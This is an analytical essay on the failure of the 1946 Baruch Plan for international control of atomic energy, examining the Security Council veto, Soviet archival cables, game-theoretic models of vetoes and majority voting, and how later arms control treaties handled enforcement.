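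Nobody could have imposed such a penalty on the United States in 1946. It would have had to give something up in advance, for example by placing some of its bombs or plutonium where it could not take them back if it halted the process. Eberstadt's suggestion at the August meeting was a small step towards this. The United States would first hold the bombs in trust, then a United Nations force would hold them, and finally they would be destroyed. He wanted to balance the risks to each side as much as possible. But his first stage left the bombs in American hands, so the Soviet Union would have had no guarantee during the early disclosures, when it most needed one.

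The example leaves out a good deal. In it, the first state discloses honestly, but a real government could show the agency some of its mines and hide the rest. The first state can also estimate the chance of completion, whereas Moscow was dealing with a plan whose middle stages did not exist. Finally, each state has a single, settled position, whereas Baruch, Acheson and the generals disagreed about when the United States should give up its bombs.

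The most serious omission is that both weapons programmes continued during the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the use of the bomb against Japan led the Soviet Union to speed up its project and Britain to restart its own. The United States kept adding to its stockpile. The Soviet Union could therefore wait for its own bomb instead of reaching an agreement, and that option grew more valuable over time. If waiting is worth 5, the first state should begin only if it puts the chance of completion at about 56 per cent or more, and that threshold rises as its first test approaches. A growing American stockpile would also have made it more damaging for Moscow to reveal its secrets and then see the agreement fail.

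Stalin may never have made this kind of calculation. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. If so, no rearrangement of the stages would have produced an agreement. But Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. A leader who believes this sees almost no chance that the agreement will be completed, so he will refuse to go first even if he would have liked the final result.

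## Whether the veto caused the failure

Brief accounts of the talks tend to cite the veto as a reason they failed. The historian David Holloway, in his commentary for the Wilson Center, writes that the Baruch Plan was not adopted because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Department of Energy history gives two reasons: Moscow would not surrender its veto, and it abstained in December 1946 because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. These reasons are separate, since a government that objected to the missing ban would have abstained even if Baruch had never mentioned the veto.

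### Where historians put the blame

The argument that the veto demand prevented a possible deal rests mostly on Baruch's inflexibility. Bechhoefer and Wu thought the Americans missed an opportunity in early 1947. Zaidi and Dafoe rely on Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon* more than on any other book, and it supports their account that Baruch oversold the veto issue at home and left himself little room to compromise. But the Soviet concession Bechhoefer had in mind concerned majority votes in the control agency, and a treaty would have needed much more.

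James Chace also thought Washington had missed a chance, but he dated it to 1945, in a 1996 Foreign Affairs article reposted in Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020). By Chace's account, Secretary of War Henry Stimson decided that August that using the atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into policies Washington wanted was bound to fail and might start a secret arms race. Stimson began drafting a memorandum to Truman. If the chance was lost in the months that followed, Baruch's clause came too late to be the cause.

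Other historians place the main cause in Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Holloway, Vladislav Zubok, and Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko for the view that Stalin was committed to his own bomb from August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Herken and Barton Bernstein have written more about Washington, where officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to give them diplomatic leverage. John Lewis Gaddis describes a growing sense of insecurity in 1945 and 1946, as the two governments quarrelled over Europe and Iran. Larry Gerber's 1982 article connects the Baruch Plan with the origins of the Cold War, and David Kearn's 2010 article treats it as part of a quest for atomic disarmament.

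### What Stalin and Molotov wrote

Radchenko obtained a set of cables from Stalin's papers in a Moscow archive, most from the last three months of 1946. They are the best direct evidence of what Soviet leaders told each other about the talks.

The Soviet position was already causing concern in Moscow. According to Holloway, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote on 12 October to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, the head of the bomb project. He complained of a "passive defense" that made Moscow appear to oppose the whole idea of verification. Skobeltsyn did not favour the American plan either. Zaidi and Dafoe quote his opinion that any international control organisation would probably be American in practice.

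On 27 October Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 97-98*, sent Stalin the four-point proposal he planned to end his General Assembly speech with. The proposal made a ban on military atomic energy a top priority and did not mention inspection. The next day Stalin answered written questions from an American news agency and called strict international control necessary. He also said that Russia had no atomic bomb, as UPI (1946) reported, which was true, although his crash programme to build one was more than a year old.

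In *Cable No. 198*, Molotov (1946) gave American criticism as his reason for adding a fifth point, on control and inspection. He also wrote that if the Assembly adopted the point, his government would have to submit more specific proposals. He apparently had no detailed scheme ready.

Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030*, agreed on 9 November. He wanted control of the atomic ban to be permanent, but thought control of general arms reductions should end once states had made the cuts, because after that it was "not to our advantage". He also suggested adding the Americans' own text on control to the Soviet proposal, so that Moscow could call the result a Russian-American proposal. He approved some instructions from Molotov on the veto for internal use, and said Soviet speeches should stress that "we have never misused the right of a veto". Molotov must have sent those instructions in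 another message, because his cable of 7 November does not mention the veto.

Later that month, Molotov (1946) proposed two control commissions in *Cable Nos. 423-424*, a temporary one for arms reductions and a permanent one for the atomic ban. He suggested leaving out the words that showed the first would be temporary, since those words would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. Stalin (1946) replied in *Incoming Cable No. 2151*, "I agree."

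The cables show that both men watched foreign opinion closely and changed their proposals in response to it. They are also evidence against the idea that Stalin rejected atomic inspection in principle, since he told his foreign minister in secret that inspection should be permanent. But the inspectors would have worked under the Security Council, where he had a veto, and he did not say what they could see in the Soviet Union. None of these five cables mentions the Soviet bomb programme.

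Holloway thinks that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly, and that a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan served this purpose. Holloway infers this from the cables and Stalin's other decisions. The inference fits Molotov's concern with criticism well, but Stalin does not state such an aim in the cables.

### Would Stalin have stopped his bomb?

Gromyko's later statement is the most direct testimony that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Holloway takes it from a biography by Gromyko's son Anatolii, published in Moscow in 2009. Gromyko was giving his opinion, some forty years later, of a man who rarely explained himself to his diplomats. He did not claim to have heard Stalin say it or to have seen an order. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the same words from Holloway, so their citation is not independent evidence.

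A private conversation in October 1946 supports the same conclusion. The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his government was not interested in the Baruch proposals. According to the Department of Energy, he said it wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not induce Moscow to accept any form of inspection. That conclusion was too strong, because less than three weeks later Stalin approved inspection bodies in principle, and in June 1947 Gromyko presented a scheme for periodic visits.

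The size of the Soviet programme is stronger evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that it cost more in absolute terms than the American one, although the war had ruined the country. They also report that Stalin expected either to catch up with the United States or to compensate with larger conventional forces. Having spent so much, Stalin was unlikely to give up the programme for a place in an agency where his opponents had most of the votes.

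Even so, the programme does not prove that Stalin would have refused every bargain. The United States also went on making bombs during the talks, and its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. A government may keep building because it has no agreement yet. Historians have good reason to think Stalin would have refused to stop, but nobody has published a record of him considering and rejecting an offer that would have removed the American bombs.

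### Would Washington have given up its monopoly?

American officials left many more records, which show that they disagreed. A State Department paper from early 1946 warned that the country's lead in atomic energy would "wane with the passage of time" and urged action before other nations had bombs. On this view, control was in the American interest because the monopoly would not last.

Many others thought the American lead would last long enough to be useful. General Groves believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to exploit poor ore. In 1948, a year before the Soviet test, he compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that most policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead and felt sure the United States would keep its lead for that long. Groves would have given up the weapon only after an enforceable ban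 on war.

Zaidi and Dafoe go too far when they write that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and negotiated only for propaganda. In August, Baruch's team was privately asking American officers how and when the United States should dispose of its bombs, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only publicity. In November, according to Dekanozov (1946), a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Ambassador Smith reported Truman's interest in atomic control and asked to see Stalin. This approach does not show that Truman would have made concessions, but it suggests he had not yet given up on an agreement.

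The Department of Energy history finds that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the control agency or the staged transition. They refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls, a term they had not defined. This was different from a settled decision to keep the bomb, though it would have looked much the same to Soviet leaders.

### The quarrels over Europe and Iran

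US-Soviet relations were deteriorating before Baruch spoke. In February and March 1946, a Soviet spy ring became public, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past their agreed withdrawal date, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The two governments already disagreed about Poland, Romania and Germany. Zubok thinks Truman's decision to end wartime aid may have encouraged Moscow to act alone. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy.

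By 1948 American officials thought the deadlock had little to do with voting rules. In the State Department's *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire of August 2, 1948*, they agreed with the British that the underlying issue was much broader than atomic energy and included the Soviet Union's whole attitude to the world community. By then they had a reason to say so, because faulting Soviet conduct in general kept blame off the American plan.

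Distrust only partly explains why each government wanted the other to go first. Barnard and his colleagues designed their scheme for governments that did not trust each other, and they finished it in the same weeks as the crisis over Iran. The Soviet offers also became more accommodating as relations worsened, when they should have hardened if trust had decided the matter. Gromyko proposed an inspection scheme in 1947, and Vyshinsky agreed to a simultaneous ban and control system in autumn 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. Moscow may have made these offers because it expected a refusal, as Goldschmidt suspected, but in that case mistrust affected how each side read an offer as much as what it was willing to offer.

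### If Baruch had dropped the clause

If Baruch had told the Commission in July 1946 that the United States would leave punishment to the Security Council under its existing rules, Gromyko would have lost his argument that the plan undermined the Charter. The disputes over inspection, ownership and the timing of a ban would have remained. According to the Department of Energy, Gromyko had in fact rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

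Gromyko raised three objections in December. Dropping Baruch's clause would have answered his objection about the veto and perhaps part of his objection about the Security Council's role, but not his demand that a ban come first. Soviet objections to majority voting also went beyond that clause. In 1948 Vyshinsky complained that the agency would itself act against violations by majority vote. However, a New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, noted that the Commission's reports had not spelled out the agency's exact relationship to the Council.

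The debate over the Soviet proposal of June 1947 is the closest thing to a test of whether the veto caused the failure. The proposal kept the Security Council's veto over punishment, but the experts who rejected it objected to its weak inspection as well as its enforcement. They would have objected to the inspection just as strongly if the Americans had accepted the veto a year earlier.

A concession on the veto could still have done some good. Acheson and Doyle both wanted the talks to concentrate on what the control agency would do, and the delegates might have reached the hard questions about inspection sooner. If Moscow had then made its 1947 offer in 1946, before Baruch's allies had committed themselves to his report, more of them might have been willing to explore it. The most likely gain was a limited system of visits to declared sites rather than the Baruch Plan. Even Goldschmidt,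 who later regretted the rejection of the Soviet offer, at first gave it little chance.

### If Moscow had accepted it

If Gromyko had accepted the whole American plan in July 1946, including the veto clause, the United States would still have had to turn Baruch's speech into a treaty. Baruch's delegation had not yet settled the conditions under which the country would give up its bombs.

The treaty would then have gone to the Senate, where 33 of the 96 members could have defeated it. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Republicans were less favourable to international control than Democrats, and the Republicans won a Senate majority that November. The senators could still have approved a treaty with the stages that Vandenberg wanted, because the early steps would have required little of the United States, and the harder decision would have come years later, under another Congress.

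By then the United States would have had a much larger stockpile and probably still a small army. Some officials would have argued, with some justification, that inspectors could not be sure of finding every Soviet plant. An American government might have kept the promise, but the records give more reason to expect delay than compliance.

Stalin never tested the promise, so Truman never had to decide whether to give up the bomb. If Acheson was right that the clause would make no difference against a great power, Stalin could have accepted the clause without losing much militarily and deprived Baruch of his best public argument. He may have valued the veto too highly, or he may have feared that the Americans would then ask for their uranium survey.

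### Was the failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They list the unequal effects of the stages, the conflict between inspection and security, weak support in both capitals, growing tension and confused policymaking. They call the veto strategically irrelevant. They think better policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement, and that only very different circumstances might have. Their examples include equal military power on the two sides and Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, a speculation they take from Zubok.

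The judgement is persuasive about the veto, because the two governments held incompatible positions on inspection, ownership and timing that did not depend on how the Council voted. It is less persuasive about the causes taken together, because Zaidi and Dafoe also say that they were interrelated.

A long list of obstacles makes failure look more certain than it was if one change could have removed several of them. A different Soviet leader, for instance, might have accepted more inspection, which might have strengthened the Americans who wanted a deal. In an invented example, an agreement needs a willing Soviet leader, a willing American government and a form of inspection that both can accept, and each has a one in five chance. If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is less than 1 per cent. If all three depend on the same underlying hostility, so that they come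 together or not at all, the chance is 20 per cent.

Historians cannot test whether the veto caused the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they have a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and they advise readers to learn from the decisions along the way instead of from the result. They also acknowledge that little historical work exists on the Soviet side, which can distort the comparison. Historians can follow the arguments of Baruch's aides, Acheson and the generals, but they often see Stalin only approving a cable, so American policy looks muddled and Soviet policy looks fixed. Skobeltsyn's letter and Molotov's revisions suggest more argument and adjustment in Moscow than the older evidence showed, and further documents could change the picture again.

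### Why both sides kept arguing about the veto

The veto gave the Americans a simple argument to make to the public. Few newspaper readers could judge how many inspectors a diffusion plant needed, but anyone could see why a criminal should not sit on his own jury. The issue also drew attention away from when the United States would give up its bombs. The headline above Kihss's report on the December vote mentioned the veto twice but did not mention inspection, ownership or stages.

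According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Craig and Radchenko think it mattered to American policymakers that the Soviet Union take the blame if the talks failed. Ambassador Smith had recommended a similar approach in June 1946, suggesting that Washington, if it could do so sincerely, offer to discuss the control of all weapons on condition that Moscow accept unhampered inspection. If the Soviet Union refused, he wrote, its "pretensions will have been exposed for what they are worth". In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the vote of ten to nothing a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal.

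Moscow found the subject just as useful. Soviet delegates had to defend closed borders and secret factories when they argued about inspection, but on the veto they could defend the Charter, which the United States had signed, and a voting rule it had insisted on. According to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Molotov said in his October speech that the Baruch Plan would upset the Charter, and suggested that the "hubbub around the veto" came from people who wanted to give the bomb's worshippers a free hand. Another report, in Papers Past, has him saying that abolishing the veto would mean the liquidation of the United Nations. Baruch had asked for an exception only for atomic violations, but it was easier to attack the plan as abolishing the veto altogether.

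Neither government had to reveal or surrender anything to keep this argument going, and it continued after the atomic talks had stalled. In August 1948, American officials were unsure whether Britain planned to use the coming General Assembly to attack Soviet conduct as a whole or to include atomic energy in a debate about Soviet "obstructive tactics with respect to voting".

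## Why great powers refuse to be outvoted

At San Francisco in 1945, the American and Soviet governments both argued that no great power would accept a duty to act on a decision it had opposed. If they were right, the strongest states will not join an international institution unless they have a veto, which would prevent the institution from acting against them. Political scientists and economists have since built formal models of parts of this problem, which help to show when it arises and which kinds of decision avoid it.

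### How vetoes narrow the possible agreements

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared countries by how easily their institutions can change policy. He used the term "veto player" for any person or body that must agree to a change. He assumed that each player has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. The policies that could replace the existing one form the "winset". Adding a veto player can shrink this set but never enlarge it, because any change that four players accept is also acceptable to any three of them.

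Suppose governments are choosing a level of international inspection from 0 (none) to 10 (unlimited access), and currently have none. A state whose ideal is 5 prefers any level between 0 and 10 to no inspection. A state whose ideal is 3 accepts levels up to 6, and a state whose ideal is 1 accepts levels up to 2. If all three must agree, they can choose only a level below 2. Adding a fourth state with a veto and an ideal of 4 would change nothing, since it accepts everything the others could agree on. A state with a veto and an ideal of 0 would block every change.

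The number of vetoes therefore matters less than how far apart their holders' positions are. Tsebelis also showed that moving one player further from another along the same line never enlarges the winset, the set of agreements that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Britain and France had vetoes in 1946 too, but they voted with the United States on the main atomic resolutions, so removing their vetoes would have made few new agreements possible. The American Senate was a more important veto player than either, because the United States could not ratify a treaty without it.

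Tsebelis did not assume that change is good, and he recognized that someone who likes the existing policy will want many veto players. But he pointed out that an agreement should be compared with what happens if the players fail to agree, which may be worse than the present. This was true of the atomic talks, because their failure would lead to an arms race rather than a permanent American monopoly. The worse the result of failure, the wider the range of agreements each player will accept. If failure were as bad for everyone as a policy at −2 on the inspection scale, the state with an ideal of 1 would accept levels up to 4 instead of 2. Moscow, however, expected to have its own bomb if the talks failed, so failure looked less frightening to it than to the American scientists.

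A veto can also protect an institution once it exists. Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* that courts and civil servants gain independence where policy is hard to change. By the same reasoning, if a treaty had let the control agency order surveys and let only the Security Council cancel them, the Soviet Union would have needed American consent to stop one.

### When a majority decision can enforce itself

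The losing side in a national legislature normally has to obey the law, but a sovereign state that loses a vote in an international organisation can often ignore the result. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) examines when such a state would comply even though nobody could force it to.

In the model, an organisation of equal members faces an endless series of proposals. A proposal works only if every member takes part, and each then receives a benefit *B*. Taking part costs a supporter less than *B* and an opponent more than *B*, and only the member itself knows its cost. No member can predict which side it will be on in future. In each period the members vote and then decide separately whether to take part. If anyone defies the vote, cooperation ends for good.

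In one of the paper's examples there are two members, the benefit is 1 each, and taking part costs one member 0.5 and the other 1.2. The supporter gains 0.5 and the opponent loses 0.2, so together they gain 0.3. Since either could be the opponent next time, both do better in the long run if they go ahead whenever one of them wants to. On any single occasion, though, the opponent does better by staying out. It will comply only if

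*C* − *B* ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)]*U*

Here *C* is the opponent's cost, so the left side is what the opponent saves by defying the vote. *U* is the average gain it expects in each later period if cooperation continues. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the next period matters compared with this one. It is lower when a government is impatient or may soon lose office, or when the organisation rarely makes decisions.

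Maggi and Morelli found that members do best under majority rule when their patience, δ, is above a critical value. Below that value, unanimity is the best rule they can sustain, and it never requires a member to carry out something it opposed. A compromise such as a nine-tenths majority does not help impatient members. A member that loses under the higher threshold gains just as much by defying the vote, and membership is worth less because the organisation acts less often.

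Majority rule is also easier to sustain when members have similar preferences, because members that often agree gain more from the organisation and so have more to lose by leaving it. When proposals differ in importance, the best arrangement for a middle range of the discount factor δ is unanimity on high-stakes proposals and majority rule on low-stakes ones. Maggi and Morelli compare this with the European Union, which decided most matters by majority but kept unanimity for foreign and security policy.

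The assumption of equal members fits the Security Council badly. In their conclusion, Maggi and Morelli suggest that a state with less to lose from a break-up is harder to punish, so the best system might give only the powerful members a veto. That is close to Article 27, but they offer it as an "initial intuition" and do not prove it.

### An illustration of staying after losing a vote

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A state has lost a vote, and complying will cost it 10 now. If it complies, it stays in the organisation and gains an average of 2 in every later period. If it refuses, it loses its membership and gains nothing more. With a discount factor of *d*, its future gains are worth

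2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d*/(1 − *d*)

The state complies if this is at least 10, which requires *d* to be at least 10/12, or about 0.83.

| Illustrative case | Cost of complying now | Average gain in each later period | Lowest *d* at which the state complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Minor technical matter | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Matter of vital interest | 40 | 2 | 0.95 |
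| State gains little from membership | 10 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| State expects to lose by staying | 10 | −2 | None |

The average gain depends on how often the state expects to win. Suppose each vote it wins is worth 6 and each vote it loses costs 10. If it wins three votes in four, its average gain is 2. If it wins only half, it loses an average of 2 per period. It needs to win 62.5 per cent of votes to break even. A state that expects to lose most votes therefore has no future gain to weigh against the cost of complying, and it will not accept majority rule however patient it is. More patience makes it less willing, because it then gives more weight to the votes it will lose later.

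Membership may have benefits that do not depend on votes. If belonging were worth another 5 per period, the state that wins half its votes would gain an average of 3 and would comply if *d* were at least 0.77. An institution can therefore keep a permanent minority as members if it gives them large enough benefits of this kind.

How often the organisation votes also matters. A state that values next year at 95 per cent of this year passes the test in the starting case if votes are annual. If the organisation votes once a decade, the discount factor from one vote to the next falls to about 0.6, which is too low to pass, so the state refuses.

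### The Soviet Union as a permanent minority

In Maggi and Morelli's model, members accept majority rule because each may be in the majority next time. The Soviet government had little reason to expect that, since it could rely on only two of the Council's eleven votes. It belongs in the last row of the illustration's table. Tsebelis quotes Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French political thinker, who argued that if nobles had only one vote each among the people, "they would have no interest in defending" the common liberty, because most resolutions would go against them.

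The votes that Baruch wanted to exempt from the veto also had the highest stakes, because the majority might have ordered an embargo or an attack. Such votes would have been very rare, so Moscow could not have expected to make up for a defeat in the next one. In its daily business, by contrast, the control agency would have made frequent decisions about surveys, licences and accounts.

The Soviet concessions followed the same division, covering the agency's daily work but not punishment. This resembles the arrangement that Maggi and Morelli derived for decisions of different importance, but their members have equal prospects, whereas a permanent minority should resist majority rule even on small matters. Perhaps Moscow saw some other benefit in a control system, such as an end to the American stockpile. It may also have thought that losing a vote on a survey would do little harm as long as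 Soviet guards controlled entry to the site.

The model also fits the American side. Baruch's delegation offered to give up the veto over punishment, but General Kenney wanted one over the disposal of American bombs. The model supports Acheson's view that changing the voting rule would not have bound the Soviet Union. A government that expects to lose by obeying will either refuse to join or defy the vote. But this was only one obstacle, since Coe and Vaynman's condition for safe inspection would have had to hold under any voting rule. There is also no direct evidence that Stalin weighed future votes in this way. His published cables on the talks show that he cared about the veto, but not why.

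### Acting without the Council

A powerful state may still be able to act when a veto blocks an institution it belongs to. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) modelled bargaining between states that have conflicting interests and can each veto an agreement. One of them, a superpower, can also act outside the institution, alone or with an ally. He found that this outside option helps the superpower win agreements that another state would otherwise veto, although it usually has to accept less than it wants.

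In an invented example, a superpower wants military action at level 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a rival permanent member wants level 1. Each loses one point for every step between the outcome and its ideal. If the superpower can act only through the Council, a veto leaves the outcome at 0, so the rival will accept nothing above 2. Now suppose that the superpower can carry out the full action alone but loses 4 points by doing so. It will then accept a resolution only at 6 or above, because anything lower is worse for it than acting alone. The rival would rather have 6 than 10, so the two can agree on a level between them, and the rival withholds its veto to get a more limited action.

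The superpower's threat to act alone has to be believable. If the burden of acting alone were 12, the superpower would rather leave things at 0, and the rival could safely use its veto. Voeten found that uncertainty about whether the superpower would act alone can lead to unilateral action that every state would prefer to avoid. In the example, the rival might wrongly believe that the burden is 12 and veto a resolution at 7. The superpower would then act alone, leaving both worse off than if the resolution had passed.

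The United States had an outside option of this kind against a state caught building bombs, so a Soviet veto over punishment mattered less than Baruch implied. But short of war, the United States could not send inspectors around the Soviet Union or take over its uranium mines without Soviet consent, so its outside option could not replace Soviet membership of the treaty. Moscow also had an outside option, which was to finish its own bomb.

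Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that great powers that can act alone still go to the Council partly to send information. When a body whose members have varied interests approves a policy, foreign governments and their publics learn something about the coercing state's intentions and the policy's likely consequences, which affects how much support the state receives. This suggests a use for the veto that Baruch overlooked. A suspicious government in Asia or Eastern Europe would have learned little from seven votes against the Soviet Union in a Council friendly to Washington. It would have found a vote that Moscow could have blocked, but did not, far more persuasive.

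The veto may also give its holder a larger share of whatever a committee achieves. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) models bargaining in which members without a veto receive none of the benefits from the committee's decisions. The paper examines whether a deadline, or more members without a veto, would reduce this advantage, and applies the results to the Security Council. The model's extreme outcome comes from how it represents bargaining, and elected members of the real Council do gain from peace. Still, a permanent member that gave up its veto would lose bargaining power on ordinary business as well as protection against punishment.

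### Why lasting agreements are harder to negotiate

Maggi and Morelli found that cooperation is easier to enforce when governments care about the future. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) showed that the same concern can make an agreement harder to reach.

In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce the one they choose. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. They hold out until one gives way, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. Once they have a deal, each is tempted to cheat, and cooperation ends permanently if one detects the other cheating. Enforcement works when the states are patient, cheating is detected quickly, and the deal is not too lopsided, since the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them.

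When both deals are enforceable and neither state gives way at once, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / *r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]

Each state gains *x* − *y* in every period from getting its preferred deal instead of the other. The costs of having no agreement are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, so a patient state has a low *r*. The delay grows as *r* falls, because a better deal that lasts for decades is worth a long wait and a patient state minds waiting less.

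In one of Fearon's examples, each state gains 20 per cent more from its preferred deal than from the other deal, measured against having no agreement. If the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, they take one year on average to settle, and have about a 63 per cent chance of settling within the first year. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the same formula gives an average delay of five years and an 18 per cent chance of settling within the first year. These figures describe the slowest outcome in the model.

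A voting rule is one of the most lasting terms a state can negotiate, because it affects decisions that nobody has yet thought of. Waiting also did little harm to either government during the talks, since the Americans had the bomb and the Soviets were building one. In a version of the model where each state hides how much it loses without an agreement, the state that loses less holds out longer, and its willingness to wait persuades the other to give way. On this reading, Baruch and Gromyko were each waiting for the other to concede.

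Moscow and Washington may instead have expected that no deal could be enforced. Fearon points out that states with this expectation have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for political purposes or not negotiate at all. The Commission's long study of an agency's powers fits this description, and so does the Council's unanimous resolution of March 1947. The distinction matters because states that are holding out may eventually compromise, while states that believe no agreement can be enforced will not. The records do not show which was true of the two governments, and the answer may have differed between inspection and punishment.

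The result about delay also depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. The atomic negotiators could have combined different voting rules, inspection rights and timetables in many ways. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory has no clear answer when states can offer many compromises, since patience may lengthen the delay or the states may agree at once.

Drezner (2000) found that multilateral economic sanctions failed because private firms evaded them and governments backslid after agreeing to take part, not because of bargaining. This suggests a weakness in Baruch's clause, which would have made an embargo resolution easier to pass but would have done much less to keep the embargo in force.

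### Why trade disputes are different

Great powers sometimes obey rulings against them. In 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that American tariffs on imported steel broke its rules. The European Union prepared to retaliate against American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. The United States had earlier helped to remove a kind of veto from trade disputes. Before 1995 a government that lost a case could block the ruling, but under the WTO's rules a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

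Part of this apparently strong evidence against the trap reflects which disputes states let others judge. Fearon reports that scholars have generally found good compliance with international agreements, with little need for enforcement. He also cites a reply by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that states make commitments only as deep as they expect to be able to enforce. Great powers may obey trade rulings because they submitted only disputes they could accept losing.

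Trade agreements also give the majority less power over a member. As Maggi and Morelli note, the WTO makes new rules by unanimity, and its dispute system applies rules that members have already accepted. A state that loses a case therefore keeps control over its future obligations. But prior consent cannot be the whole difference, because Baruch's supporters could have said that a violator under their clause had also consented by signing the treaty.

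The consequences of losing are a better explanation. A government that loses a trade case can remove the tariff or accept retaliation roughly in proportion to the damage, and it can reverse course later. It also brings its own cases and wins some. In the terms of the illustration, it loses little by complying and gains on average from later decisions. Maggi and Morelli found that payments between members let majority rule survive under more conditions, though not if members are too impatient. It is hard to imagine a payment that would have compensated Stalin for exposing his air defences.

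A loss in security can also weaken a state's position in every later dispute. Fearon distinguishes hard bargaining over shares from the fear that a partner will later use its gains to threaten or coerce the other side. He found little evidence of that fear in the trade disputes he reviewed. It is much more reasonable between military rivals, because a state that gives up a weapon may be unable to insist on the benefits it was promised in return. In Maggi and Morelli's model, the discount factor *d* includes the chance that a member will still be there next period. If a state's *d* would otherwise be 0.9 but it sees a 10 per cent chance each period that its rivals will destroy it or take its gains, its effective *d* is 0.81, just below the 0.83 it needs to comply in the starting case.

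American conduct has varied with the subject in this way. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Washington rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2022 a WTO panel ruled against a later set of American steel tariffs, which Washington had justified on national security grounds. This time it refused to remove them, saying the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions.

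The second steel case is not directly comparable to the first, because the WTO's enforcement had also weakened. The United States had accepted that it could not veto rulings, but it could still block the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which requires every member's agreement. It did so, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal.

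## How later arms control agreements dealt with the veto

No arms control agreement since 1952 has taken the Security Council veto away from a permanent member, which Baruch had wanted to do. Negotiators have worked around the veto instead. Some wrote treaties that set up no body in which a state could be outvoted. Others let a technical board decide whether a state had broken the rules and left punishment to the Security Council. Still others gave a treaty's own council a vote on inspections that no single state could veto. In 2015 the Security Council adopted a procedure under which a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them.

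### Treaties without a deciding body

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, and soon disagreed again over inspection. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

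The three governments solved the problem by narrowing the ban. The treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits underground tests that do not spread radioactive debris across a border. It creates no inspectorate or council and lists no penalties. Each party monitors the others with its own instruments. A party can leave on three months' notice, without anyone's consent, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

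The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty provided for no inspectors whom a government could turn away and no punishments that it could veto. But the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground, where they conducted most of their tests. Countries could also still refuse to join, as France and China did, and those two exploded bombs in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

Article II of the Partial Test Ban Treaty gives the three founders a veto over amendments, which need the votes of a majority of the parties, including all three founders. Other members wanted to extend the ban to underground tests and obtained a conference on this in January 1991. The United States and Britain opposed the change, so it could not pass.

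American and Soviet negotiators relied on national technical means again in 1972, when they limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The two countries later added on-site inspections. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that they accepted inspectors first for intermediate-range missiles, under a 1987 treaty, and only then for long-range ones, where the stakes were higher.

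START I, which covered long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994 and allowed much more intrusive inspections than the periodic visits Gromyko had offered in 1947. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that the treaty allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities, and that at certain sites foreign inspectors stayed around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. By then satellites had photographed most of the sites, so inspectors revealed less new information. Each side also had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have given either a decisive advantage.

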